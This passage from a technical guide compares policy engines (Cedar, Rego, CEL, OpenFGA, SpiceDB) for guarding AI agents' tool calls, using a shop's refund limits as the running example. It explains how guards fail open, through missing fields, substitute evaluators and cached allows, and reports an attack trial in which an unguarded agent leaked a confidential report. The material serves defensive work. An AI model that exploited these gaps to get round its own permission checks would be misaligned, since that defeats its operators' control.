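```
// A missing score lets the refund through
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context has fraud_score && context.fraud_score > 80 };

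// A missing score blocks the refund
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
unless { context has fraud_score && context.fraud_score <= 80 };
```

The version with `when` follows the usual pattern, but it has the same result as the skipped policy and no longer leaves an error in the diagnostics. If the fact is essential to the decision, the policy author should use `unless`. The identity rule needs only `context has customer_verified &&` before its existing test. One Cloud Please's corrected policy also uses `unless`, but it drops the original action and resource, so anyone copying it would block far more than the administrative endpoint.

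A Cedar schema declares which fields a request contains and whether they are optional. If `customer_verified` is optional, running the Cedar validator before deployment catches a policy that tests the field without first checking that it is present. If the schema declares the field as required, the same policy passes validation but produces an error when the guard leaves the field out. Cedar doesn't check requests against the schema automatically, so the guard has to call a separate function to do so.

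Validation also finds mistakes that ordinary traffic doesn't trigger. One Cloud Please gives the example of a permit policy that allows logins from the primary site or by an emergency account, with a typo in the second condition. Cedar evaluates that condition only when the login comes from elsewhere, so the policy works until someone needs the emergency account.

A Cedar policy can pass validation and still fail during evaluation. If a `forbid` policy reads `resource.flagged` and ticket 4812 is too new to be in the entity data, the policy fails and Cedar skips it. Arithmetic that overflows 64 bits has the same effect.

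The guard can inspect Cedar's diagnostics, which list failed policies even when the decision is Allow. It can then follow Redpanda's rule and override an Allow if one of the failed policies is a forbid. One Cloud Please suggests overriding an Allow that comes with any error. This is simpler because the guard doesn't need to distinguish forbids from permits, but a broken permit could then block a call that another permit allows. Cedar's security guidance makes developers responsible for understanding that failed policies don't count toward the decision, so a guard that reads only the decision isn't using the engine as its designers intended.

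### Substitute evaluators

Microsoft's toolkit can make policy decisions without OPA or Cedar. If its OPA backend runs in local mode and can't find the `opa` program, it uses a small built-in parser. The Cedar backend tries the Python library `cedarpy`, then the command-line program, then its own pattern matcher. Microsoft recommends these substitutes for development and testing, but the toolkit also uses them in production by default if an installation is incomplete.

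The Rego substitute supports default values, equality, inequality, `not`, tests for true values and nested fields, but not built-in functions, imports or set comprehensions. Microsoft's lists don't include `<=`, which the shop's policy uses for its $500 limit. If the parser treated the condition as false, the shop would pay no refunds. If it ignored the condition, the shop would pay refunds of any size, and the guard would receive an ordinary allow.

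The guard often can't tell which evaluator answered, because the decision format in the toolkit's main policy engine records only "opa" or "cedar". The separate AgentMesh package adds a `source` field with values such as "remote", "cedarpy" and "fallback", so a guard built on it can reject answers from a substitute. With the main engine, a team can set the Cedar mode to `cedarpy` and the OPA mode to `remote`. A missing evaluator should then cause an error, which the guard can handle by failing closed.

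Older Rego syntax can also cause a failure. The toolkit's samples use the form `allow { ... }`, which its built-in parser accepts but a current OPA rejects by default. The tutorial's five-line example would therefore work on a laptop without OPA but fail to load on a server with a current OPA. The tutorial says the built-in parser replaces OPA when OPA is missing, but doesn't mention using it when OPA rejects a file. If the backend reports an error instead of using the parser, the evaluator applies its default action. The example loads no local policy file, so that default is allow, and the evaluator would allow every call even if the policy begins with `default allow = false`.

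If an uploaded policy is invalid, the OPA server rejects it with status 400. If the deployment script ignores the error, a new server has no policy at that path and returns `{}`. An existing server presumably keeps using the previous version, so the company's new limit has no effect.

A test at start-up can detect most of these faults. Before the agent takes any work, the guard could query the backend about refunds of $500 and $501 and refuse to start unless the backend allows the first and denies the second. These queries would expose a parser that ignores the limit, a misspelled path and a policy that failed to load. The test should run again after each policy update.

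Some built-in substitutes for the policy service are complete but out of date. According to CodeTether's source code, its coding agent uses a compiled-in copy of its role permissions when no OPA address is configured. The copy may be accurate at release, but if the company later withdraws a permission, an agent running in this mode keeps it until someone installs a new build.

### Cached decisions

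A guard can store the backend's decisions and reuse them, which saves time and lets the agent keep working through short outages. If it stores only allows, a newly granted permission works immediately, but a withdrawn one keeps working until the stored allow expires. For example, if the shop lowered its refund limit from $500 to $300 and the guard kept allows for five minutes, a recently stored allow for a $400 refund could still let the agent pay it until that allow expired. Keeping allows for only a short time limits this risk. The gateway in codefly, a small open-source project, issues a short-lived signed token when it allows a call. The token carries the decision, and the plugin that runs the tool verifies it before running the tool.

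The stored decision also has to match the new request in every fact the policy uses, as agentgateway's cache showed. The shop's policy for `read_ticket` depends only on the tool's name, so one stored decision covers every ticket. Refund amounts vary between customers, so the guard would rarely find a matching decision for a refund, and caching would help little with the riskiest calls.

A guard that fails open must not store the resulting allow decision, because the unchecked permission would outlast the outage. Storing a denial caused by a failure is less dangerous, but it would keep blocking legitimate calls after the backend recovers.

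Keeping a copy of the policy near the guard avoids most of these problems. An OPA instance on the same machine can download the policies as a bundle and evaluate each request in full, including the amount, even if the central server goes down. Policy changes still take time to arrive, and Open Policy Agent describes bundle updates as "eventually consistent". The company should therefore set an alert for any instance that has gone too long without an update, and decide in advance how old a policy can be before the agent has to stop paying refunds.

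## Rego, Cedar and other languages compared for agent permissions

Some of these failures come from the policy language and would occur in any service that ran it. Cedar skips a forbid policy that causes an error, and in Rego a failed function call can make a `not` condition true. A team still choosing a backend can compare the languages by writing the same rule in each. Suppose the shop lets support staff refund up to $500 and supervisors up to $5,000.

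In Rego, the rule could look like this:

```
package support

limits := {"support": 500, "supervisor": 5000}

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "refund"
    input.args.amount <= limits[input.user.role]
}
```

The `package` and `default` lines and the test for the tool are the same as in the shop's original policy. The `limits` line maps each role to its largest refund, and the last condition requires the amount to be no more than the limit for the user's role. If the role isn't in `limits`, the comparison is undefined and the answer stays false.

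In Cedar, each role gets its own policy:

```
permit (
  principal in Role::"support",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
)
when { context.amount <= 500 };

permit (
  principal in Role::"supervisor",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
)
when { context.amount <= 5000 };
```

The `principal` line matches any user who belongs to the role, the `action` line matches only refunds, and `resource` on its own matches any ticket. The `when` clause adds the limit. Cedar finds a user's roles in entity data that the guard supplies, so if the guard sent none, Cedar would deny every refund. Cedar's basic numbers are integers, so to handle cents the shop could store amounts in cents or use Cedar's decimal type, which has its own comparison functions.

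Google designed CEL, the language of agentgateway's rules, for use inside other software. It has expressions but no policies:

```
tool == "refund" && (
  (user.role == "support" && args.amount <= 500) ||
  (user.role == "supervisor" && args.amount <= 5000)
)
```

The first line requires the tool to be `refund`. Each of the next two lines pairs a role with its limit, and `||` means either pair is enough. The host program must supply the variables `tool`, `user` and `args`, and it decides what to do with the result. In agentgateway this expression would work as an Allow rule, but as a Deny rule it would block exactly the refunds the shop permits.

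### How the languages differ

| | Rego | Cedar | CEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | any structured data | allow or deny | any value, usually true or false |
| Conflicts between rules | the author settles them | a forbid overrides every permit | the host program settles them |
| Does evaluation end? | yes, but it can be slow | yes, usually in linear time | yes, but nested tests on lists can be slow |
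| Type checking | optional, against JSON Schema | optional, against a Cedar schema | optional, if the host declares types |
| Data | the request, loaded data, web requests | the request and the entities supplied with it | variables from the host |
| Deployment | server, command line or Go library | library, or a service built around it | library inside another product |

Rego can express more than Cedar. If the shop wanted to refuse a refund when any item cost more than $200, Rego and CEL could test every item. Cedar can check whether a set contains a value but can't compare each member with a number, so the guard would have to find the highest price and send it as a separate fact. Cedar also lacks regular expressions, though it has wildcards.

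Rego's freedom means that "allow" and "deny" have no fixed meaning. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar: A New Language for Expressive, Fast, Safe, and Analyzable Authorization*, argue that each policy author has to invent a convention and that later readers may struggle to follow it. They designed Cedar, so they have an interest in the comparison, but the `deny` rule that Microsoft's toolkit never reads is a good example of the problem.

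Cedar has the opposite difficulty with approval, because it returns only allow or deny and can't return "needs approval". *OpenKedge* (2026) describes a prototype for controlling agents' changes to live systems. It annotates some Cedar rules and turns their results into an escalation to a person. Cedar itself ignores annotations, so this works only if the guard reads them. As described earlier, a match on the approval rule also doesn't show that a permit would allow the call once someone approved it. To attach a message to a forbid, Cedar accepts an annotation such as `@advice("message")` in front of the policy. The cheat sheet in Microsoft's *Tutorial 08 — OPA/Rego & Cedar Policy Backends* instead suggests adding `with advice("message")`, which isn't valid Cedar syntax.

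All three languages guarantee that evaluation ends. Cedar has no loops or recursion, and *How We Built Cedar* reports a machine-checked proof of termination. While writing the proof, the developers found that their model of Cedar's validator could run forever on some inputs, which testing would probably have missed. OPA rejects rules that refer to themselves, but a Rego policy can still search through combinations of data, which Cutler and colleagues say can take exponential time in the worst case. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Performance* recommends a "linear fragment" of Rego for fast decisions, in which OPA goes through the policy once without searching. The refund rule fits within this fragment because it looks up one limit by role.

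OPA can download data along with its policies, so it could hold the shop's staff list itself, whereas Cedar needs the application to supply the relevant entities. *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) says Cedar has structured ways to work out which data a request needs. One of them, level-based validation, limits how many links a policy may follow from one entity to the next, so the guard only has to fetch entities within that limit. None of the three languages keeps track of earlier requests. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) names this as a limit of Cedar for agents whose permissions depend on the order of their actions.

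OPA is easier to deploy if the team wants a server it can start immediately. Cerbos, which offers a competing authorisation service, points out that Cedar comes as libraries with only experimental foundations for a local authorisation agent, so the integrator has to design the production service. A team on AWS can avoid that work by using a managed service.

### Why adding an allow rule never blocks anything

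As mentioned earlier, one `allow` rule in Microsoft's tutorial was meant to block file deletion but allows every other tool instead. The policy's three `allow` rules are alternatives, so together they mean:

```
allow = (tool is web_search) or (role is admin) or (tool is not file_delete)
```

The rules give these results:

| Call | Search rule | Admin rule | "Not file_delete" rule | OPA's answer |
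|---|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst searches the web | true | false | true | allow |
| An analyst runs code | false | false | true | allow |
| An analyst deletes a file | false | false | false | deny |
| An administrator deletes a file | false | true | false | allow |

Of all possible calls with a tool name, the policy refuses only file deletion by someone who isn't an administrator. The author presumably thought of the last rule as a filter that every call must pass. Conditions inside a single rule do work that way, so the correction is to put the filter there:

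```
default allow := false

permitted if input.tool_name == "web_search"
permitted if input.role == "admin"

allow if {
    permitted
    input.tool_name != "file_delete"
}
```

An analyst can no longer run code, and an administrator can no longer delete files.

Cedar's `forbid` keyword makes the mistake less likely, because `forbid (principal, action == Action::"FileDelete", resource);` blocks deletion and can't grant access to anything. But an author can still make the same mistake by writing a `permit` for every action `unless` it is `FileDelete`. In agentgateway, the CEL expression `mcp.tool.name != "file_delete"` allows every other tool in an Allow rule but works as intended in a Require rule.

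### Checking policies against tool schemas

A tool that an agent reaches through MCP comes with a description of its arguments in JSON Schema, a standard format for describing data. AWS's AgentCore converts these descriptions into a Cedar schema and checks every policy against it. For the refund tool, a schema could look like this:

```
entity Role;
entity User in [Role];
entity Ticket;

action refund appliesTo {
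  principal: [User],
  resource: [Ticket],
  context: { amount: Long }
};
```

The first three lines declare the entity types and let users belong to roles. The rest declares that users can make refunds on tickets and that each request carries a whole-number amount. With this schema, Cedar's validator rejects a policy that misspells `amount` or compares it with text. In plain Rego, a misspelt field only makes its condition undefined, so the mistake shows up as an unexplained denial or, under `not`, an unexplained approval.

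Cedar's validator checks each policy against every combination of action, principal type and resource type that the schema allows. This matters for agents because different tools take different arguments. For example, a policy that covers all actions might test `action == Action::"refund" && context.amount <= 500`. The `read_ticket` action has no `amount`, but the validator still accepts the policy because the first test is always false for that action, so Cedar never evaluates the second.

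OPA can also check Rego against JSON Schema, so in principle the shop could reuse the tool's description. But the schema would have to describe the guard's whole `input`, in which `args` has a different shape for each tool. Cutler and colleagues add that OPA's checker has no careful specification and no proof that it catches every type error. Without schema checking, Rego can compare values of different types. It ranks null below every number, so a refund with an amount of null satisfies `amount <= 500`.

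Type checking cannot verify that the limit is right. If the refund tool measured amounts in cents and the policy's author assumed dollars, the types would still match, but the intended $500 limit would be $5.

Many developers seem to skip validation. For *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 228 public code repositories that use Cedar, Rego or OpenFGA, a system discussed below, and ran each language's official validator on the policies. Between 40.6% and 55.7% of the policies failed. Some of these may have been valid when written, since current versions of OPA reject the older Rego syntax. But a team that copies a policy from a public repository should at least run the validator first.

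### How much speed matters

Cutler and colleagues also compared the speed of Cedar, Rego and OpenFGA. They used three example applications: one modelled on Google Drive, one on GitHub, and a to-do list called TinyTodo. For each size of application they generated 200 random sets of data and 500 random requests per set, and confirmed that the three engines gave the same answers. Averaged over all sizes, Cedar's median time was shorter by these factors:

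| Application | Compared with OpenFGA | Compared with Rego |
|---|---|---|
| Google Drive example | 28.7 | 60.4 |
| GitHub example | 34.4 | 80.8 |
| TinyTodo | 35.2 | 42.8 |

All the authors worked at AWS when they did this research, and the versions they tested are now old. The three examples also favour Cedar over Rego because they all involve groups within groups or folders within folders. Cedar handles these natively, whereas the Rego policies had to search a graph on every request. The paper acknowledges that Rego scales much better if the application works out the memberships beforehand. OpenFGA ran with an in-memory store that its developers intend mainly for debugging.

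The refund rule has no nested groups, so the gap would probably be smaller. Even the paper's slower results would add little delay to an agent's work. In the largest Google Drive test, Rego's median was 676 microseconds and Cedar's was 5, and 99% of Rego's decisions took less than about 1.9 milliseconds. If an agent makes 20 tool calls per ticket and the model needs two seconds to produce each one, policy decisions at 1.9 milliseconds each would add 38 milliseconds to 40 seconds of waiting, or about 0.1%.

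The gap could matter for a gateway that serves many agents, because at those medians one processor core could make about 1,500 decisions a second with Rego and 200,000 with Cedar. But the paper's timings leave out network requests and data loading, which are likely to take longer than the evaluation. For most agents, running the engine close to the guard will save more time than changing the language.

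Newer work from outside AWS tested Cedar but not Rego, so it doesn't settle the comparison. In *ARCADE*, Yelisetty, Sural and Nagarakatte (2026) connected two databases to a separate Cedar service. On a standard benchmark, throughput fell by less than 3.9% for MySQL and 1.3% for PostgreSQL. The databases call Cedar only when their own permissions refuse a request, so the slowdown depends on how often that happens.

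Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines* covers Rego, Cedar, OpenFGA and Teleport's own engine. The security firm Doyensec built the tests with Teleport's funding. Rego failed more of them than the others, partly because its functions can make network requests and return different results each time. But many entries are predictions, and some results look odd. For example, Rego failed a test with 1,000 sets of data but passed it with 10,000 and 100,000, which suggests that something other than the language affected the timing. The developers discourage using the results to compare engines because they didn't optimise any of them.

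### What a solver can prove about Cedar policies

Cedar's restrictions make it possible to check a policy against every possible request instead of a sample. In the shop's policy, let S mean that a user is in the support role, V that the user is a supervisor, and a the amount. The two permits then amount to this formula:

```
old = (S and a <= 500) or (V and a <= 5000)
```

Suppose a colleague merges them into one policy and leaves out the role test for small refunds:

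```
new = (a <= 500) or (V and a <= 5000)
```

Cedar's analysis tool compares the two policies by giving their formulas to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver looks for a request on which `old` and `new` differ. Here it finds one, such as a $100 refund by someone in neither role, and the tool reports it as a counterexample. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the policies are equivalent.

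Cedar's symbolic compiler produces these formulas from the policies and their schema. It represents the amount as an unknown 64-bit integer, and the users' attributes and roles as unknown functions, so the formulas cover any set of staff the shop might have. It must also exclude impossible data, such as two groups that each contain the other. A condition that excludes such data for all groups could leave the solver unable to reach an answer, so the compiler adds this condition only for the entities that the policy's expressions refer to. This is enough because no other entities can affect the result.

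Cutler and colleagues tested the method by splitting policies that covered several actions into one policy per action. Translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average, fast enough to check every proposed change. In 2024 they proved by hand that the translation is exact. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* announced the open-source tools in 2025 and reported a machine-checked proof.

AWS gives an example of an error that most reviewers would miss. A photo application lets owners see all their photos and lets other users see public ones. A developer splits the policy into two permits and adds a forbid for private photos. The tool reports the new version as less permissive, because the forbid also stops owners from seeing their private photos.

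The tool can also examine a single set of policies and report permits that have no effect because a broader permit already covers them. In a Cedar version of Microsoft's faulty policy, it would flag the permit for web searches. That would strongly suggest that the rule about file deletion allows far more than its author intended.

Two equivalent policies can both be wrong. Both versions of the shop's policy allow a refund of −$100, because −100 is below every limit. Some payment systems might treat a negative refund as a charge to the customer. Comparing the two versions would not reveal this error. The shop would have to compare its policy with one that permits only positive amounts.

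The proof also covers only the Cedar policy, not the code that turns a tool call into a request or the guard's YAML rules. If the guard stops at a local rule that allows the $900 refund, nothing the company has proved about its Cedar policy will affect that payment.

A team that also wrote its local rules in Cedar could use the solver to compare its local permits with the central policy. A result of "equivalent" or "less permissive" for the local permits would prove that no local allow overrides a central denial. The team would have to repeat the comparison whenever either one changed.

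A similar tool for Rego would be hard to build. Rego derives from Datalog, a logic language for querying data, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether two Datalog programs are equivalent. Teams that use Rego have to rely on tests and replayed requests.

### Why AWS chose Cedar for AgentCore

In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, AWS argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted, so the policies around an agent have to be easier to reason about than the agent itself. It considers natural language too ambiguous for this and a general-purpose language such as Python too hard to analyse, but describes Cedar as readable, fast and amenable to mathematical proof.

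AgentCore uses these properties in several places:

- When someone describes a policy in English, a model translates it into Cedar. The validator checks the result against the tool schema, and the solver looks for policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. The model uses the errors to try again.
- When an administrator attaches policies to a gateway, the solver examines the whole set for conflicts and redundant rules, and AgentCore rejects the change if it finds any.
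- When an agent requests a list of tools, the gateway evaluates the policies with the arguments still unknown and leaves out any tool that they would always deny.

In one of AWS's examples, a permit mistakenly requires a customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum" instead of either one, and the solver proves that the policy can never allow a refund. In another, a permit allows gold customers refunds below $100, but a forbid blocks their refunds below $500, so the permit never takes effect.

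These checks find policies that contradict themselves or each other, but they can't detect a consistent policy that is wrong, such as a limit of $5,000 where the company wanted $500. The wording of requests also matters. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* warns that "Allow when A or B and C" can be read two ways, and that a request to allow refunds under $500 is incomplete because it leaves out who may make them.

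The conflict check could hinder an emergency shutdown. AWS recommends forbid policies for emergency shutdowns, but a forbid on all refunds makes every refund permit useless, which is the kind of conflict the solver reports. A company should test its shutdown policy before an emergency.

AWS created Cedar and sells AgentCore, and its article doesn't compare Cedar with Rego or CEL. Readability and fast evaluation wouldn't rule out CEL, and Rego can return more flexible answers. The solver is the stronger reason to choose Cedar, especially once models write the policies, because a model can produce plausible policies faster than people can review them.

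### Having a model write the policy

A solver can compare a generated policy with what the company wants only if someone has stated that precisely. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, present a system that builds this statement first and has a model write the policy afterwards. Suppose the shop's requirements are:

1. Support staff may refund up to $500.
2. Supervisors may refund up to $5,000.
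3. No one may refund an order that is more than 90 days old.
4. Everything else is forbidden.

The model first proposes a schema, then a map of how the sentences fit together. Here the first two sentences give separate ways to get permission, and the third restricts both. The model also translates each requirement into a short Cedar condition. A person or another model reviews and approves each piece.

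AutoCedar then calculates two kinds of boundary from the approved pieces. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, such as refunds of up to $500 by support staff on recent orders. A ceiling is the most that the policy may allow. For each kind of action, the finished policy has to lie between them:

```
floors ⊆ requests the policy allows ⊆ ceiling
```

The model writes a policy, and Cedar's solver checks it against these boundaries. If the model left out the 90-day restriction, the policy would exceed the ceiling. AutoCedar would return an instruction to tighten it, with a counterexample such as a supervisor's refund on a 100-day-old order. If the model wrote `< 500` instead of `<= 500`, the policy would fall short of the floor, and AutoCedar would return an instruction to loosen it. The boundaries stay fixed, so the model can't pass the check by changing them.

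Joining the floors together already gives a policy that passes, as Vatsa and colleagues point out. The hard part is therefore to state the requirements correctly, and the results bear this out. When the researchers supplied the boundaries themselves, AutoCedar met them in all 221 benchmark tasks, at an average cost of less than five cents. When it had to work from written requirements, it made mistakes, though far fewer than the same model did without it:

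| Test | AutoCedar | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Policies equivalent to the reference policy, out of 200 | 178 | 132 |
| Requests that the generated schema could express, out of 316 | 270 | 253 |
| Requests decided correctly, out of those it could express | 268 | 109 |

AutoCedar had 22 failures in the first test. Three runs didn't finish. In the other 19, the policy met its boundaries, but the boundaries were wrong. In 17 of these 19, a floor included requests that the reference policy denies, so the solver certified a policy that was too permissive. The requirements in this test were clearer than usual because a model had written them from structured specifications.

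The experiments didn't test AutoCedar with human reviewers, although a company would depend on them. In a small study, 14 people preferred its policies in 82 of 98 answers, but they were judging finished policies rather than approving individual pieces. Even so, asking a reviewer whether one line of Cedar matches "support staff may refund up to $500" seems much more realistic than asking them to approve a whole policy.

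Mostofa and colleagues had models write policies in several languages from each repository's code, comments and documentation, without showing them the existing policy. A second set of models used the same material to produce test requests with expected answers. After automatic repairs, at least 99% of the policies passed validation, but they gave the expected answer less often:

| Language | Agreement with the expected answers |
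|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 98.2–99.6% |
| Cedar | 82.0–86.5% |
| Rego | 76.3–80.2% |

This suggests that Rego is the hardest language for models, but each language had its own set of repositories, and those that use Rego may have more complicated rules. The two sets of models could also have misread the same comment in the same way. A policy that gives the wrong answer to one request in five needs more work before use, even if it passes validation.

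### Relationship-based systems

OpenFGA and SpiceDB work differently from the other engines. Both follow the design of Zanzibar, Google's internal permission system. They store relationships, such as "this agent handles this customer", in a database and answer questions by following them. In SpiceDB, a rule that an agent may read only its own customers' tickets could look like this:

```
definition user {}
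definition agent {}

definition customer {
  relation handler: user | agent
}

definition ticket {
  relation customer: customer
  permission read = customer->handler
}
```

To decide whether the support agent may read ticket 4812, SpiceDB finds the ticket's customer and then that customer's handlers. If a manager reassigns the customer, the application updates one stored relationship without changing any policy.

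AuthZed's *Policy Engines Don't Work for AI Authorization. Here's Why* (2026) argues that agents need this approach. Policy engines are fast only once they have the data they need, and someone has to collect that data for every request. Collecting it becomes harder as people share documents with agents, add them to teams and change their access during a task. AuthZed also expects organisations to have many more agents than staff. The company sells SpiceDB as a hosted service, so it benefits if readers agree.

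The objection is strongest for permissions on individual documents and customers. It hardly applies to the refund limit, which depends on a role and an amount that the guard already has. AuthZed concedes that policy engines suit decisions where the request contains all the data needed.

Its criticism of Cedar is weaker. It takes an example policy that gives one user access to one photo and concludes that every further photo would need another policy. But Cedar can express the general rule:

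```
permit (principal, action == Action::"read_ticket", resource)
when { principal in resource.customer.handlers };
```

This single policy covers every ticket, provided `handlers` is a group in the entity data. AuthZed also compares nearly 200 lines of Cedar data and schema with 20 lines for SpiceDB. But the SpiceDB version, as printed, accepts only accounts and albums as members of a photo, so it couldn't give a user access to anything.

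Cutler and colleagues reproduced both of OpenFGA's example applications in Cedar and Rego, which shows that policy engines can express relationships. However, the engines don't maintain the relationship data. For the policy above, the guard would have to fetch the ticket, its customer and the current handlers before each request. That is easy if they are all in one database, but much harder if the answer depends on millions of memberships spread over several systems.

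OpenFGA's *Policy Engines vs. Relationship Engines* makes a similar distinction. It recommends a policy engine when decisions depend mostly on attributes and the data is readily available, and a relationship engine when the data is too large to send or changes constantly. Relationship engines can also list what an agent may access, such as the tickets it may read. This helps agents that search documents, because the search can exclude forbidden ones from the start.

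The two approaches overlap. OpenFGA and SpiceDB can both attach conditions written in CEL to relationships, so the shop could put its refund limit there. But if it doesn't otherwise need a relationship database, running one to compare an amount with 500 would be a lot of work for little benefit. If the shop later uses both approaches, the guard will have to merge another verdict for each engine added.

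### OPA since its founders joined Apple

A company may also wonder whether OPA's future is secure now that its creators have left Styra for Apple. According to Teemu and colleagues, Apple uses OPA to control access to its cloud services, which gives it a reason to keep the project healthy.

The commercial tools around OPA changed more than the engine did. Styra began moving several of them into the OPA project, including its enterprise version of OPA for policies that use a lot of data, a control plane that builds and distributes policies, and Regal, which checks Rego code for common mistakes. Companies that relied on Styra for these tools could therefore keep using them, but now depend more on the community or their own staff for maintenance.

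The 2025 roadmap kept the monthly releases and included better type checking and faster rule lookup, two areas where Cedar has an advantage. It didn't include a solver like Cedar's. A company that already has working Rego policies and people who understand them has little reason to switch because of the move to Apple. A company that is starting from nothing and wants proofs about its policies has a better reason to choose Cedar, if it can build the approval step and the surrounding service itself.

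## Rules about session history, data flow and human approval

OPA and Cedar decide each request from the data available to them and do not track earlier requests. The shop's central policy allows a $200 refund, so it also allows three in a row to the same customer, although it would deny a single refund of $600. The local rules hold each of the three for approval, but a different supervisor could approve each one without knowing about the others. The agent could also pay six $100 refunds without any review.

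Whether an action is safe also depends on what the agent has read. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to the chat service Slack. Posting a meeting summary is harmless at first, but once the agent has read a confidential document, the same tool call could leak it. The request may look the same in both cases, so the policy has to take earlier events into account.

### Sending the history with each request

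One solution is for the guard to record what happens and send the record with every request, as in the Agent Control Specification (ACS). According to Microsoft, the ACS engine keeps no state that could affect a later verdict, so the guard has to put everything relevant into the `snapshot` it sends.

Suppose the shop's guard stores how much it has refunded each customer in the past 30 days and sends the sum as `refunded`, a field name of the shop's own choosing. The limits can then apply to the running total. This version leaves out the rule for `read_ticket`:

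```
package support

total := input.snapshot.refunded + input.policy_target.value.amount

valid_refund if {
    input.tool.name == "refund"
    input.policy_target.value.amount > 0
}

default verdict := {"decision": "deny", "reason": "not_permitted"}

verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
    valid_refund
    total <= 100
} else := {"decision": "escalate", "reason": "refunds_over_100"} if {
    valid_refund
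    total <= 500
}
```

Three $200 refunds to one customer now get these verdicts:

| Refund | `refunded` | `total` | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 200 | escalate |
| Second | 200 | 400 | escalate |
| Third | 400 | 600 | deny |

If the guard leaves out `refunded`, `total` is undefined and the default denies the refund. The test for a positive amount matters more here than for single refunds, because a refund of −$400 would lower the running total and allow more refunds later.

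The limit can fail if the guard keeps its total for the wrong unit. If it keeps a total for each ticket, a customer who opens three tickets gets the full limit three times. If it keeps one for each session, the total returns to zero whenever someone restarts the agent.

The policy can't prevent a race between calls either. If a customer has had no refunds and the agent requests ten $100 refunds in one step, the guard may check them in parallel. Every snapshot then shows a total of zero, so the policy allows all ten and the shop pays $1,000 without review. To prevent this, the guard can lock the customer's record while it queries the policy and adds the amount to the total if the refund is allowed. It then releases the lock and runs the tool if the policy allowed the refund. If several copies of the guard are running, they need to share the lock. A refund that times out should stay in the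 total until the payment system confirms that it failed, since the money may have been sent.

### Tracking what the agent has read

For confidential data, the guard can keep labels instead of totals. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes labelling the data an agent reads, carrying the labels over to anything produced from it, and checking them before each tool call. Text based on several sources gets the restrictions of all of them.

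In one of its examples, an agent answering Alex's emails has read one from Priya with a preview of the quarterly sales, and one from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco the second, so only Alex may read a text based on both. The agent therefore can't reply to Marco without review, even if its reply doesn't mention sales. If Priya had copied Marco in, the agent could reply without review.

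In ACS, the guard lists the labels of the agent's sources under `snapshot.ifc.source_labels`, and the manifest gives each tool's clearance. A policy can compare the two, here with three levels that the policy's author has defined:

```
levels := {"public": 0, "internal": 1, "confidential": 2}

cleared if {
    every label in input.snapshot.ifc.source_labels {
        levels[label] <= levels[input.tool.clearance]
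    }
}
```

If the `allow` rule for an email tool requires `cleared`, and the tool's clearance is "internal", the agent can't send emails after reading something confidential. A misspelt label also blocks the email, because `levels` has no entry for it. But an empty list of labels passes, so if the guard fails to label some data, the policy treats it as harmless. A verdict can include labels for a tool's result, but the guard has to store them and send them back with later requests.

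Missing data can also defeat a more elaborate policy. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams messages allows a message if the context is trusted or if every member of the channel may read the content. Otherwise it refers the message to a person. To check the members, the policy requests the list from the server and removes everyone who may read the content. If the server's reply had no `members` field, Rego would build an empty set, nobody would be left, and the policy would allow the message. Requiring at least one member would prevent this.

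Labels only get stricter as a session goes on, so one confidential file can block every later email. Microsoft's prototype reduces this problem by storing untrusted text in variables, outside the main model's input. A second, quarantined model then extracts the facts the agent needs.

### A language that keeps its own records

The other solution is to build the history into the policy language. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language with its own monitor, which checks each tool call and keeps records between calls. The policy's author declares where data comes from and where it may go, how each operation changes the data's labels, and what each tool does. The author also writes two lists of permissions, one for the user and one for the application, and sets how many times each permission can be used. Every action needs a permission on both lists, so the stricter list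 applies.

A permission for the shop could look like this:

```
payment.refund("4812") {
  args: [ticket, amount]
  quota: 2
  where: { amount: range(1, 250) }
}
```

Agenra counts uses rather than dollars, so this permission caps the total for ticket 4812 at $500 by allowing two refunds of up to $250 each. It would refuse a third refund of $10 even if the total were still under $500. The Rego policy with a running total works better for limiting money.

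Shivakumar and colleagues' main example is an agent that may send the public part of a confidential report to Alice once. The agent refers to stored results by name, so it can't submit the confidential report while claiming that it is the public summary. When it tries to send an email, the monitor does the following:

1. It looks up the actual values and combines their labels.
2. It checks that data with this label may leave by email, that the text came from the approved redaction tool, and that the address matches the one from the company directory.
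3. It looks for a permission with a use left on each list.
4. It deducts the uses before the tool runs, and doesn't return them if the tool fails.

The monitor's core is compiled from Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The researchers proved that every call the monitor admits has a permission on both lists and that no permission exceeds its quota. The proofs assume that calls run one at a time, which a lock enforces. They also assume that the Python code around the core translates policies correctly and runs exactly the call the core checked.

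Quotas make a policy harder to edit safely, because widening a permission can block a legitimate task. Suppose a policy lists two single-use permissions, the first to delete record B and the second to delete record A, and the monitor uses the first one that fits. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either record. If the agent deletes A, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B. But it can delete A again, which the original policy forbade.

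Agenra can certify that an edit keeps every sequence of calls that was possible before. In a test with 51 edits, it certified all 21 that did so and none of the 30 that didn't. The researchers wrote these edits themselves, so the test doesn't show how well the check handles ordinary maintenance. A certified edit can still be unsafe. For example, raising the report's limit from one email to two passes the check but lets the agent send the report twice.

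The monitor can't make up for a missing rule. The first version of the report policy let any public text go to Alice, including an attacker's. In trials with that policy, an unguarded agent running on the model Qwen sent the raw report in 15 of 20 attacks. Agenra and a simple guard that the researchers wrote by hand each reduced this to zero. The agent completed only 5 of the 20 tasks with or without a guard. Since Agenra blocked no more attacks than the handwritten guard, the reason to choose it, on this evidence, is its ability to check edits.

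### How much of a written policy depends on history

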